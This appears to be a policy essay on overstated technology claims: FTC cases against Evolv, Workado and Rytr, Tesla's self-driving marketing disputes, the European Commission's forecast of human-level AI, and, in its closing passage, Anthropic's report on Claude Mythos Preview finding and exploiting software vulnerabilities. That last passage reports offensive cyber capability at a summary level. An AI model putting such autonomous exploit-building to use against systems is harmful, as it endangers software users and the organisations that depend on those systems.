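The FTC had to show only that the advertising claims for Express lacked a "reasonable basis", not that the scanner was useless. Under the agency's policy statement on substantiation (FTC, 1984), a company that says "tests prove" something must have those tests. If an ad doesn't refer to specific evidence, the evidence required depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. By these criteria, claims about a school scanner need strong evidence, because a missed weapon can kill someone and carrying test weapons through the machine is fairly cheap.

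Evidence gathered after making a claim does not excuse the company, though the FTC may decide not to sue if the claim proves true. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* traces this principle to an earlier case in which the FTC warned that an unsupported claim breaks the law even if the product works as advertised. The rule therefore covers hype that later comes true, at least in advertising.

All five FTC commissioners voted for the case against Evolv. The first charge concerned false and unsupported claims about the scanner, and the second the supposedly independent test. The court approved the settlement on December 5, 2024. Under the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or AI only if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence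 for them. The order therefore restricts these claims but does not ban them, although EFF described it as a ban and asked what the company had left to sell.

The order also let schools that had signed contracts between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. It excluded schools and districts that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Presumably these customers had been able to judge the product for themselves. Utica, the district where the stabbing cited in the complaint took place, may have signed slightly too early to qualify, since its board bought the scanners in March 2022. Schools that cancelled would owe no future fees, but the order did not give them a refund of past payments.

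Two Republican commissioners, neither of whom defended Evolv's advertising, disagreed about whether the FTC could give schools a right to cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no power to create this right. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the section of the FTC Act used in this case allows injunctions but not refunds. She thought releasing schools from future payments rewrote their contracts and came close to a refund. Ferguson thought the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority" but had stayed within it. The order returned no past payments and only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had allegedly won by deception.

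Evolv Technology (2024) said that the FTC's inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the agency had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Because Evolv settled, no court ruled on the dispute. Evolv's investors separately claimed that it had overstated the scanner's effectiveness, and in April 2026 they asked a court for initial approval of a $15 million settlement (Law360, *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*).

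The case also came late. The FTC began investigating in October 2023, a year after the stabbing, according to StateScoop's *AI weapon-detection firm 'deceptively' advertised to schools, venues, says FTC*. The number of schools with scanners roughly doubled between March 2023 and the settlement.

### Why schools kept the scanners

Evolv estimated that the customers who could cancel provided only about 4 percent of its recurring revenue. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, found little sign that many would leave. They wrote before the 60-day cancellation period ended. An investment fund affiliated with their publisher also held Evolv shares.

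Still, the school officials interviewed had practical reasons for using the scanners. Before relying on them, the safety director in Madera, California, had asked law-enforcement officers to carry "every weapon imaginable" through them. His counterpart in Niagara Falls liked that Express showed where on the body an object was, so guards knew where to search. A scanner could be worth having even if it fell well short of its advertising, and a school that gave it up would need another way to screen people at the door.

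Some districts also pointed to a fall in the number of weapons confiscated. Atlanta had confiscated 30 guns by the spring of the year before it installed Express, and seven by the same point in the year after. The scanners may have persuaded students to leave their guns at home, but confiscations would also fall if the scanners missed guns or students avoided them. Atlanta's safety director said that some students had passed guns in through windows and side doors.

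### Operation AI Comply

The FTC presented the Evolv case as part of a wider campaign. On September 25, 2024, it had announced Operation AI Comply, five cases involving deceptive claims about AI or harmful uses of it. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) names the companies. DoNotPay had promised a chatbot with the legal expertise of a human lawyer. Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold business opportunities, and Rytr sold a writing assistant. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) describes the first four as ordinary deception cases and the Rytr case as a new kind of case.

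The FTC continued to act against exaggerated AI claims after President Trump took office in January 2025. That April it acted against Workado, which advertised its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. Workado had said that it developed the detector using blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had trained it only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The detector may have done much better on academic writing, but Workado advertised it to people checking all sorts of text.

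The commissioners approved the final order 3–0. Like Evolv, Workado must now have competent and reliable evidence before making claims about how well its detector works.

One of Rytr's tools wrote customer reviews, often adding specific details that the user had not supplied, and subscribers could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC argued that the tool's only likely use was to produce fake reviews, and that by selling it Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people. The agency did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what the tool could do. The commissioners approved the case 3–2 and banned Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, but the order did not last.

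Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* reports that Holyoak noted there was no evidence that anyone had posted the reviews. Both argued that honest customers might want help describing their own experiences. By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and he and Mark Meador, another Republican, were the FTC's only remaining members. On December 22 they set the order aside. Inside Privacy reports that they found no violation of the law in the original complaint and considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to look for such burdens.

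The FTC said at the time that it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and it has. In February 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described proposed orders against sellers whose technology, according to the FTC, required users to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. The orders would bar the sellers from falsely claiming that a product will use AI to increase profits. The FTC used almost the same wording in its 2025 settlements with Ascend Ecom, FBA Machine and Empire Holdings Group, in cases it had filed under the previous administration.

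Cases about false claims continued after the change of administration partly because commissioners don't have to agree about the dangers of AI to bring them. The FTC can compare an advertisement with the evidence behind it, as it would for any other product. Such cases also suit an administration that wants the AI industry to grow. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said of Workado that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI companies to reach customers.

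The Rytr case required more of the FTC than the cases against Evolv and Workado, whose products allegedly did less than advertised. The agency pursued Rytr because its tool worked well enough to be misused. To hold the company liable, the FTC had to judge how customers were likely to use the tool and whether its honest uses mattered. Ferguson had rejected that reasoning in 2024, when he was in the minority, and a year later he had the votes to reverse it.

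## Driver assistance sold as self-driving

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their speed for miles while the driver watches the road. Tesla has sold a system of this kind since 2016 as "Full Self-Driving", although the driver must supervise it at all times. California's motor-vehicle agency ruled in December 2025 that the name broke state law. Britain has gone further and, from January 2027, will let companies advertise a car to drivers as "self-driving" only if the government has approved it as self-driving.

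Hype about these systems can lead directly to injuries, because a driver who believes that a car drives itself may stop looking at the road. By contrast, a school that believed Evolv's advertising still had guards at the door.

### Assistance and automation

Engineers describe driving automation with a scale from SAE International, a standards body. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, sets out the scale in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

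| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the driving |
| 1 | One part of the driving, such as steering or speed | The rest |
| 2 | Several parts at once | Watches the road and stays ready to act |
| 3 | All the driving | Stands by to take over if the system asks or fails |
| 4 | All the driving, but only in certain places or conditions | Nothing within those limits |
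| 5 | All the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2, so the person in the driver's seat is still the driver.

A Level 2 system can improve a great deal and still need supervision. If a car made one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, it would seem to drive itself on almost every trip. But an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year and never watched the road would face such a mistake about once a month.

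### What Tesla said

Tesla's main claims came over about seven years:

- In 2014 it introduced the name Autopilot, according to Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars. Tesla's explanation was that an aircraft with an autopilot still needs a pilot.
- In 2016 Musk predicted that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by "next year". The prediction appears in *Battiato v. Tesla Inc. et al*, a complaint by Tesla buyers.
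- Later in 2016 Tesla announced that all the cars it was producing had "Full Self-Driving Hardware", and published a video of a car apparently driving itself.
- From May 2021 its website said that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

The name Full Self-Driving describes a product on sale, so anyone could check it by using the car. The hardware claim was largely a forecast, like Musk's prediction, although it sounds like a fact about the car. Nobody could know that the cameras and computer were sufficient until somebody had written software that drove safely with them. The buyers allege that Tesla knew it had no reasonable chance of keeping these promises, which Tesla denies.

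Musk also has a personal stake in the outcome. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him that could be worth $1 trillion. Its targets include a million robotaxis in operation and 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, which typically costs $99 a month.

### What drivers think the names allow

In 2019 IIHS tested whether a system's name alone changes what people consider safe. It asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names, without brands or descriptions. Each driver answered questions about two of the systems, chosen at random.

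Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. About 800 people answered questions about each name, so the 15-point gap on hands-free driving is too large to be due to chance.

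IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of one of three systems, roughly 200 for each. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports how many were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The table shows those answers alongside the 2019 figures, which InsideEVs' *IIHS* breaks down by system name.

| System | Thought hands-off driving safe, from the name alone (2019) | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving (2022) |
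|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% |

Names alone don't explain the differences among the three groups, since Super Cruise's name least suggests self-driving, yet its users were not the most cautious. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods while a camera checks that they are watching the road, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The three groups also differed in age and sex. A name probably shapes a driver's first impression, and the car's design and daily use then reinforce or correct it.

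When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated crashes involving Autopilot, it also identified problems that a new name would not fix. It found that the system encouraged drivers to trust it because it did so much of the driving and was easy to switch on, while its controls did too little to keep them attentive.

The confusion extends well beyond Tesla's customers. CCAV's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation by the British government's unit for self-driving vehicles, cites a 2022 survey of 2,000 UK car owners. Fifty-two percent wrongly believed they could already buy a car that drives itself, almost the same share as four years earlier. The government's own research found that people learn the difference between assistance and self-driving mostly from the media, advertising and branding. One driving instructor said that drivers rarely engage fully with the manufacturer's instructions,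 which contain many of the warnings.

### The California case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can stop a company from selling cars in the state. It began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. The Drive reported that the DMV's 2022 accusation covered the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features and two statements on its website, one promising trips with no action required and the other saying the driver only had to get in and tell the car where to go. In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences.

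In its defence, Tesla pointed to its many warnings that drivers must supervise the system. Its lawyers also said that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Insurance Journal (2024). WardsAuto reports that Tesla described "self-driving" as "aspirational", argued that the state had implicitly approved the names by tolerating them for years, and claimed a right to free speech.

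An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and rejected these defences that November. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's marketing, gives the fullest account in *FSD false advertising case*. The judge found the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". In a passage quoted by The Daily Dot, the judge said a reasonable consumer would probably believe that such a car could travel safely without a person's "constant, undivided attention". Tesla said its website's promise of trips requiring no action from the driver described the future, but the company had written it in the present tense.

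The judge did not find the word Autopilot unambiguously false but concluded that Tesla had used its ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. This is close to what LaCroix and his co-authors call glosslighting.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, December 16, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word Autopilot before it would suspend the dealer licence.

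Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that by February 17, 2026, Tesla had also stopped using Autopilot in its California marketing, so neither suspension took effect. Customers received no money from the case. The judge considered restitution but rejected it because no one had quantified any customer's loss.

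Tesla then sued the DMV to overturn the ruling. Tesla argues that the agency didn't show that California consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The judge had considered surveys of people who saw Tesla's marketing, so the dispute is partly about what counts as proof of confusion. IIHS's 2019 survey can't resolve this because its respondents saw only a name, without Tesla's warnings. No ruling in Tesla's suit had been reported by early December 2026.

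Buyers have found it harder to act against Tesla than the DMV did. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue together over the hardware claim. The judges held that the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the claim, and did not decide whether it was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The DMV could act on the advertising without tracing who had read it. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

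European regulators had more leverage because Tesla needed their approval to offer the system. When the Dutch regulator approved a more restrictive version in April 2026, it stated that a car with the system "is not self-driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that German officials called the name misleading. By October, Tesla's European websites were using "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

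### Tesla's driverless taxis

Some Teslas now carry passengers without a driver. Tesla began robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. By December 2026, an outside count put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which started carrying passengers in Austin in September and in Dallas in November.

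Tesla says its robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles. It has not made clear whether that includes miles driven with a supervisor or miles from testing before the paid service began. Waymo, the American market leader, had passed 200 million by August. Neither total is evidence of safety without a count of crashes on comparable roads.

Tesla's service operates in limited areas, mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers still supervise the cars because of California's rules, Kothari notes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

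These taxis partly fulfil Musk's broader forecast of driverless Teslas, though far later than he suggested, but they don't make the older product claims true. Tesla told buyers that their cars already had the hardware to drive themselves, and in February 2026 the DMV said that the cars advertised this way still could not drive themselves. Electrek estimates that around 4 million cars lack the promised hardware.

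Tesla has since started selling the Cybercab to private buyers for $29,990, with a compulsory subscription of $299 a month and deliveries due to start in December, according to Klender (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*. The first owners will not be able to use the car at all, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, so they will again be paying for a capability they cannot yet use.

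### Britain reserves the words

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences in Great Britain:

- The protected-terms offence stops businesses from using listed words to promote a vehicle, or equipment for one, unless the government has approved the vehicle as self-driving.
- The confusion offence covers any commercial communication likely to make drivers think that an unapproved vehicle can travel autonomously, whatever words or pictures it uses. An insurance advertisement showing such a car with nobody driving could break this rule.

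In July 2026 the UK government put regulations before Parliament that set out the protected words. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists them as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The rules take effect on January 7, 2027. A company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one feature rather than the whole car. The maximum penalty is an unlimited fine, two years in prison or both, and directors can be personally liable.

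The British rule is stricter than California's settlement with Tesla. The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving" once Tesla added "(Supervised)". According to CCAV's consultation, a company would commit an offence by calling an unapproved car "self-driving" even if it added that the car operates under human supervision. Advertising "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval" would also be an offence, which rules out the defence Tesla tried in California.

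The rule prohibits even some true statements. A television advertisement cannot say that a company has applied for permission to let its car drive itself, because viewers may associate the car with self-driving and miss that the company has only applied. This restricts honest advertising, but only for a short time if the application succeeds. It also means a court doesn't have to decide what a reasonable consumer would have believed, which took California four years.

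"Autopilot" is not on the list, so prosecutors would have to rely on the confusion offence. CCAV thought a company might be able to use such a name without misleading anyone. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry-funded body that polices British advertisements, asked in its consultation response what "confusing" would mean and who would enforce the rules from day to day (ASA (2025)). Its existing test is whether an advertisement would change a consumer's decision about a purchase, which suits cases where a driver overpays for software better than cases where someone who already owns the car falls asleep while driving.

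Both offences apply only to promotion aimed at people who might use the vehicle, and CCAV says they do not cover communications between developers and investors. Musk could presumably still tell shareholders that unsupervised driving was a year away, and drivers could read about it in the news.

### If the technology catches up

A ban on the word "self-driving" would stop making sense once cars could drive themselves. The EU's ban on emotion recognition has a similar weakness, because it rests partly on the technology's poor scientific basis, which could improve. Britain avoids the problem by reserving "self-driving" for approved vehicles. Approval is open to any vehicle that qualifies, so Parliament does not have to predict when the technology will be ready.

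In Britain, to count as self-driving, a vehicle must control itself without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It must also be safe, which the government's draft standard defines as at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A Level 2 system fails the first requirement however rarely it makes mistakes, because it depends on somebody watching. Tesla could call its cars self-driving if it removed that need and proved them safe. The FTC's substantiation rule lets a company judge for itself whether it has enough evidence before it advertises, whereas in Britain a regulator will judge the evidence first.

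This only works if companies can apply for authorisation. The marketing rules start in January 2027, but the government aims to have the full authorisation scheme in place in the second half of that year. Until then, ministers can list a vehicle as self-driving under a 2018 law, and companies may use the protected words to market listed vehicles. A slow or overcautious regulator could still keep an accurate description out of advertisements for months.

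Approval also leaves room for confusion about where a vehicle can drive itself. A vehicle may qualify because it can do so in some circumstances, perhaps only on motorways. Because the two marketing offences do not apply to approved vehicles, its maker could call it "self-driving" without committing either, although its owner would still have to drive it through town. General advertising law would still prohibit misleading claims about where the system works, but the owner would have to know the limits before looking away from the road.

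## The European Commission's forecast of human-level AI

The European Commission proposes EU laws and manages the EU's budget. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI would probably approach human reasoning the following year. When a campaign group asked for her evidence, the Commission pointed to statements by the heads of Anthropic, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Tesla had made its forecasts to car buyers and investors, whereas in this case a government body repeated the forecasts of an industry it regulates and subsidises.

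The forecast was poorly supported, but by December 2026 AI had come closer to fulfilling it than its critics had expected. Official documents show that the Commission used the prospect of human-level AI to argue for public computing centres. There is much weaker evidence that it led the EU to delay parts of the AI Act.

### Where the forecast came from

In February 2025, von der Leyen said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." By May this had become the Commission's own view. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, she recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

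She gave no source for either date. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, since the EU had committed 90 percent of the current one in advance, and she cited AI, along with floods and heatwaves, as an example of something nobody could plan for. That argument works even if the forecast is wrong, because it is risky to fix spending years ahead if the expected date can move by 24 years in about five years.

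The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) used freedom-of-information rules to ask for Ursula von der Leyen's sources for the forecast. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied quotes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them.

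These men may know things that outsiders don't, such as how well unreleased models perform. But all three benefit if governments expect rapid progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts would be. The Commission could also have used the *International AI Safety Report*, whose contributors included experts nominated by the EU. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) refers readers to that report.

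On November 10, 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, more than 200 people had signed their letter. The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", and warned that she was feeding a speculative bubble (letter's opening reproduced in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

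The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* also quotes a spokesperson who said responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios". This is a sensible position, but von der Leyen had given only one scenario, with a date. However, she had said "approach", while MLex's summary of the letter describes her as predicting that AI would reach human-level reasoning.

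### Public money for computing

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published six weeks before the May speech, had already stated the same expectation. It said that the next generation of advanced models should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", but cited no source for this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The plan describes it as AI that matches human capabilities across complex and varied tasks.

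The sentence is part of the case for "AI gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, compared with up to 25,000 in the best of the EU's existing AI supercomputers. The Commission wanted to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories from private investors, the EU and national governments. The money would come through InvestAI, a €200 billion investment drive that von der Leyen had announced at the February summit.

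The plan shows that officials used AGI as a reason to build bigger computers. It does not show that they got the idea from company leaders, because the Commission named the three executives only as sources for the later speech.

Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the ICCL, infers the connection from the Commission's language. In *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), he argues that the Commission adopted terms promoted by OpenAI and Anthropic and copied their strategy of building more data centres and using more data. But he also traces that strategy in EU policy back to at least 2021, which suggests that AGI was a new argument for something the Commission already wanted. He expects most of the data centres' processors to come from NVIDIA, in which case one of the men whose forecasts the Commission relied on could profit from its plan.

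Officials also gave reasons for having computing centres in Europe that would hold even if AGI never arrives. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that AI was central to making Europe more competitive, secure and technologically independent (Taipei Times, 2025). These reasons don't explain why the centres must be so large, since a hospital or small manufacturer can use AI without training a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Shrishak would like the EU to also support smaller systems trained on less data of higher quality.

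The gigafactories are also arriving slowly. In April 2026 the Commission counted 19 of the smaller "AI factories" but described the gigafactories as "coming soon", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. If the next generation of models brought the expected leap, the gigafactories would be too late to train those models, though Europe could still use the facilities for later ones.

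### "AI first"

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) set aside about €1 billion from existing programmes to get businesses and public bodies to use AI. The Commission wrote that current advances were "paving the way towards" AGI, which it now defined as AI able to perform any cognitive task that humans can. It used this forecast to support a programme for building advanced European models. Most of the strategy deals with existing AI, and the main problem it identifies is that only 13.5 percent of EU businesses use AI.

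The strategy asks organisations to follow an "AI first" policy. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) objects that this imposes AI on people "regardless of merit". That overstates the problem, because the Commission encourages organisations to adopt AI "while evaluating its potential benefits and risks". Its planned medical screening centres would also test tools in real clinics, which should help to catch failures like those of Epic's sepsis warning. However, asking organisations to consider AI whenever they make a decision still favours it over other tools.

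Shrishak and Birhane also list what they see as the consequences of hype. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI project, which relies on cloud contracts that cost it nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The 2025 forecast can't have caused that cloud spending, which came first. Their concern about electricity is more relevant to current policy, since the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

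### Delays to the AI Act

On November 19, 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the package would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, until companies had other support and technical standards, which they can use to show that they comply with the law.

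The private bodies responsible for writing the standards did miss a deadline of August 31, 2025. Companies were also lobbying for a delay, and in July more than 45 European organisations asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause, according to Stratfor's *EU* (2025). CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the Commission estimated the changes could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

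None of these reasons depends on when AI will match human reasoning, but campaigners dispute their merit. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) blames industry for most of the delay to the standards, a delay that some companies cited when asking for more time.

Hannah Ruschemeier, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, sees the influence of hype in the Omnibus. *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (Ruschemeier, 2026) describes an "innovation narrative" in which AI means innovation, innovation is always good and regulation gets in its way. Talk of a race with the United States and China adds urgency. Ruschemeier also argues that large technology companies produce so much of the research on AI that regulators depend on them for knowledge, which she calls "epistemic capture".

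Ruschemeier's best evidence is a proposed change to EU privacy law that would let companies use sensitive personal data to develop and operate AI. She points out that a system for making deepfakes might benefit, while a conventional algorithm used in life-saving medical research would still need to meet strict consent rules. This preference for AI is hard to justify. An inflated view of AI could explain it, but so could a wish to help European AI companies compete. She accepts that geopolitics, changing political majorities and economic trends also drove the Omnibus.

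When the ICCL asked the Commission for evidence about AI's progress, the Commission produced statements from the industry. This is a clearer example of epistemic capture than those in her essay. The Commission's answer shows where one line in a speech came from, but it doesn't show why officials rewrote the AI Act.

The forecast is also a poor argument for delay, because if AI was going to approach human reasoning in 2026, that was a reason to have the rules in force by then. In 2023, a similar belief in rapid progress helped persuade negotiators to add duties for the largest models to the AI Act. Officials can use the same forecast to justify strict rules if they fear the technology, or subsidies and lighter rules if they fear falling behind.

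The final law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but it tightens the Act in other ways. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it bans further uses of AI and gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement.

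### The forecast in December 2026

"Approach human reasoning" is too vague to mark as simply right or wrong, but AI has made enormous progress since von der Leyen's speech. It has solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades or longer, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which it proved in November 2026. Mathematicians had begun to prepare for such changes by June, when a group of them described mathematics as one of the disciplines "most fundamentally affected" by AI in a statement published by Leiden University (2026). They called for shared standards to protect human understanding and judgement.

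Software agents have improved quickly too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, shortly before the speech, the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

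A model with a 50% success rate still fails half the time, and much valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues described a "jagged frontier", with AI strongest in areas such as coding and formal mathematics and weaker at common sense, unstructured problems and physical work. AI's best-known successes of 2026 are mostly in areas where it was already strong.

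The weaker areas are improving as well. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, which still fell short on most projects. AGI, which Negele and colleagues define as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, has not arrived. They thought it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

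Von der Leyen's forecast was therefore largely right about reasoning in mathematics and programming, but premature if she meant human abilities in general. The scientists were right that her evidence was unscientific, but their claim that her statement was inaccurate now looks mostly wrong.

The critics had some reason for doubt at the time. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators found it disappointing, and some declared that AI was hitting a wall. Negele and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because a series of smaller releases had hidden how much models had improved since GPT-4. The letter's warning about a bubble could also be correct without making the forecast wrong. As Negele and colleagues noted, an investment bubble is compatible with rapid progress, since the internet changed society even though the dotcom bubble burst.

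### Why a poorly sourced forecast can come close

A salesman's forecast is weak evidence because he would probably make it whether or not it was true. Suppose that a careful observer in early 2025 gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that chief executives would predict it 90 percent of the time if it was coming and 80 percent of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the observer who hears their prediction should raise the estimate only slightly:

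(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22 percent

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the executives' prediction should hardly change the observer's estimate in either direction. The Commission was wrong to treat the prediction as conclusive, and a critic would be wrong to infer from the executives' motives that it is false. A 22 percent chance is still large enough that a government could reasonably prepare for it.

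To do better than 22 percent, the observer needs evidence that would look different if progress were slow, such as test results over several years or forecasts by people with nothing to sell. The Commission could have used such evidence to argue that human-level reasoning might come soon, without promising it for 2026. Instead, it asked what chief executives expected. The same method would have led it to believe Elon Musk's 2016 prediction about self-driving Teslas.

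## Claude Mythos Preview and the government response in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software better than almost any human. Over the next three months, American officials warned bank chiefs about the model, President Trump signed an order on testing models like it, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models for more than two weeks.

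Unlike the European Commission's forecast, Anthropic's claims were about an existing model, which outsiders could test if the company let them. Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building attacks, but are less clear on whether it was much better at finding flaws. The first officials to respond acted before any of these results were public.

### What Anthropic said on April 7

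In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. An attacker has to find the first and build the second. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), made claims about both:

- AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
- Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
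- It had found nearly all of them, and built many exploits, with no human steering.
- Models this capable would soon spread, and the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

Anthropic's own researchers published the evidence the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In a broader test on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked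 Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

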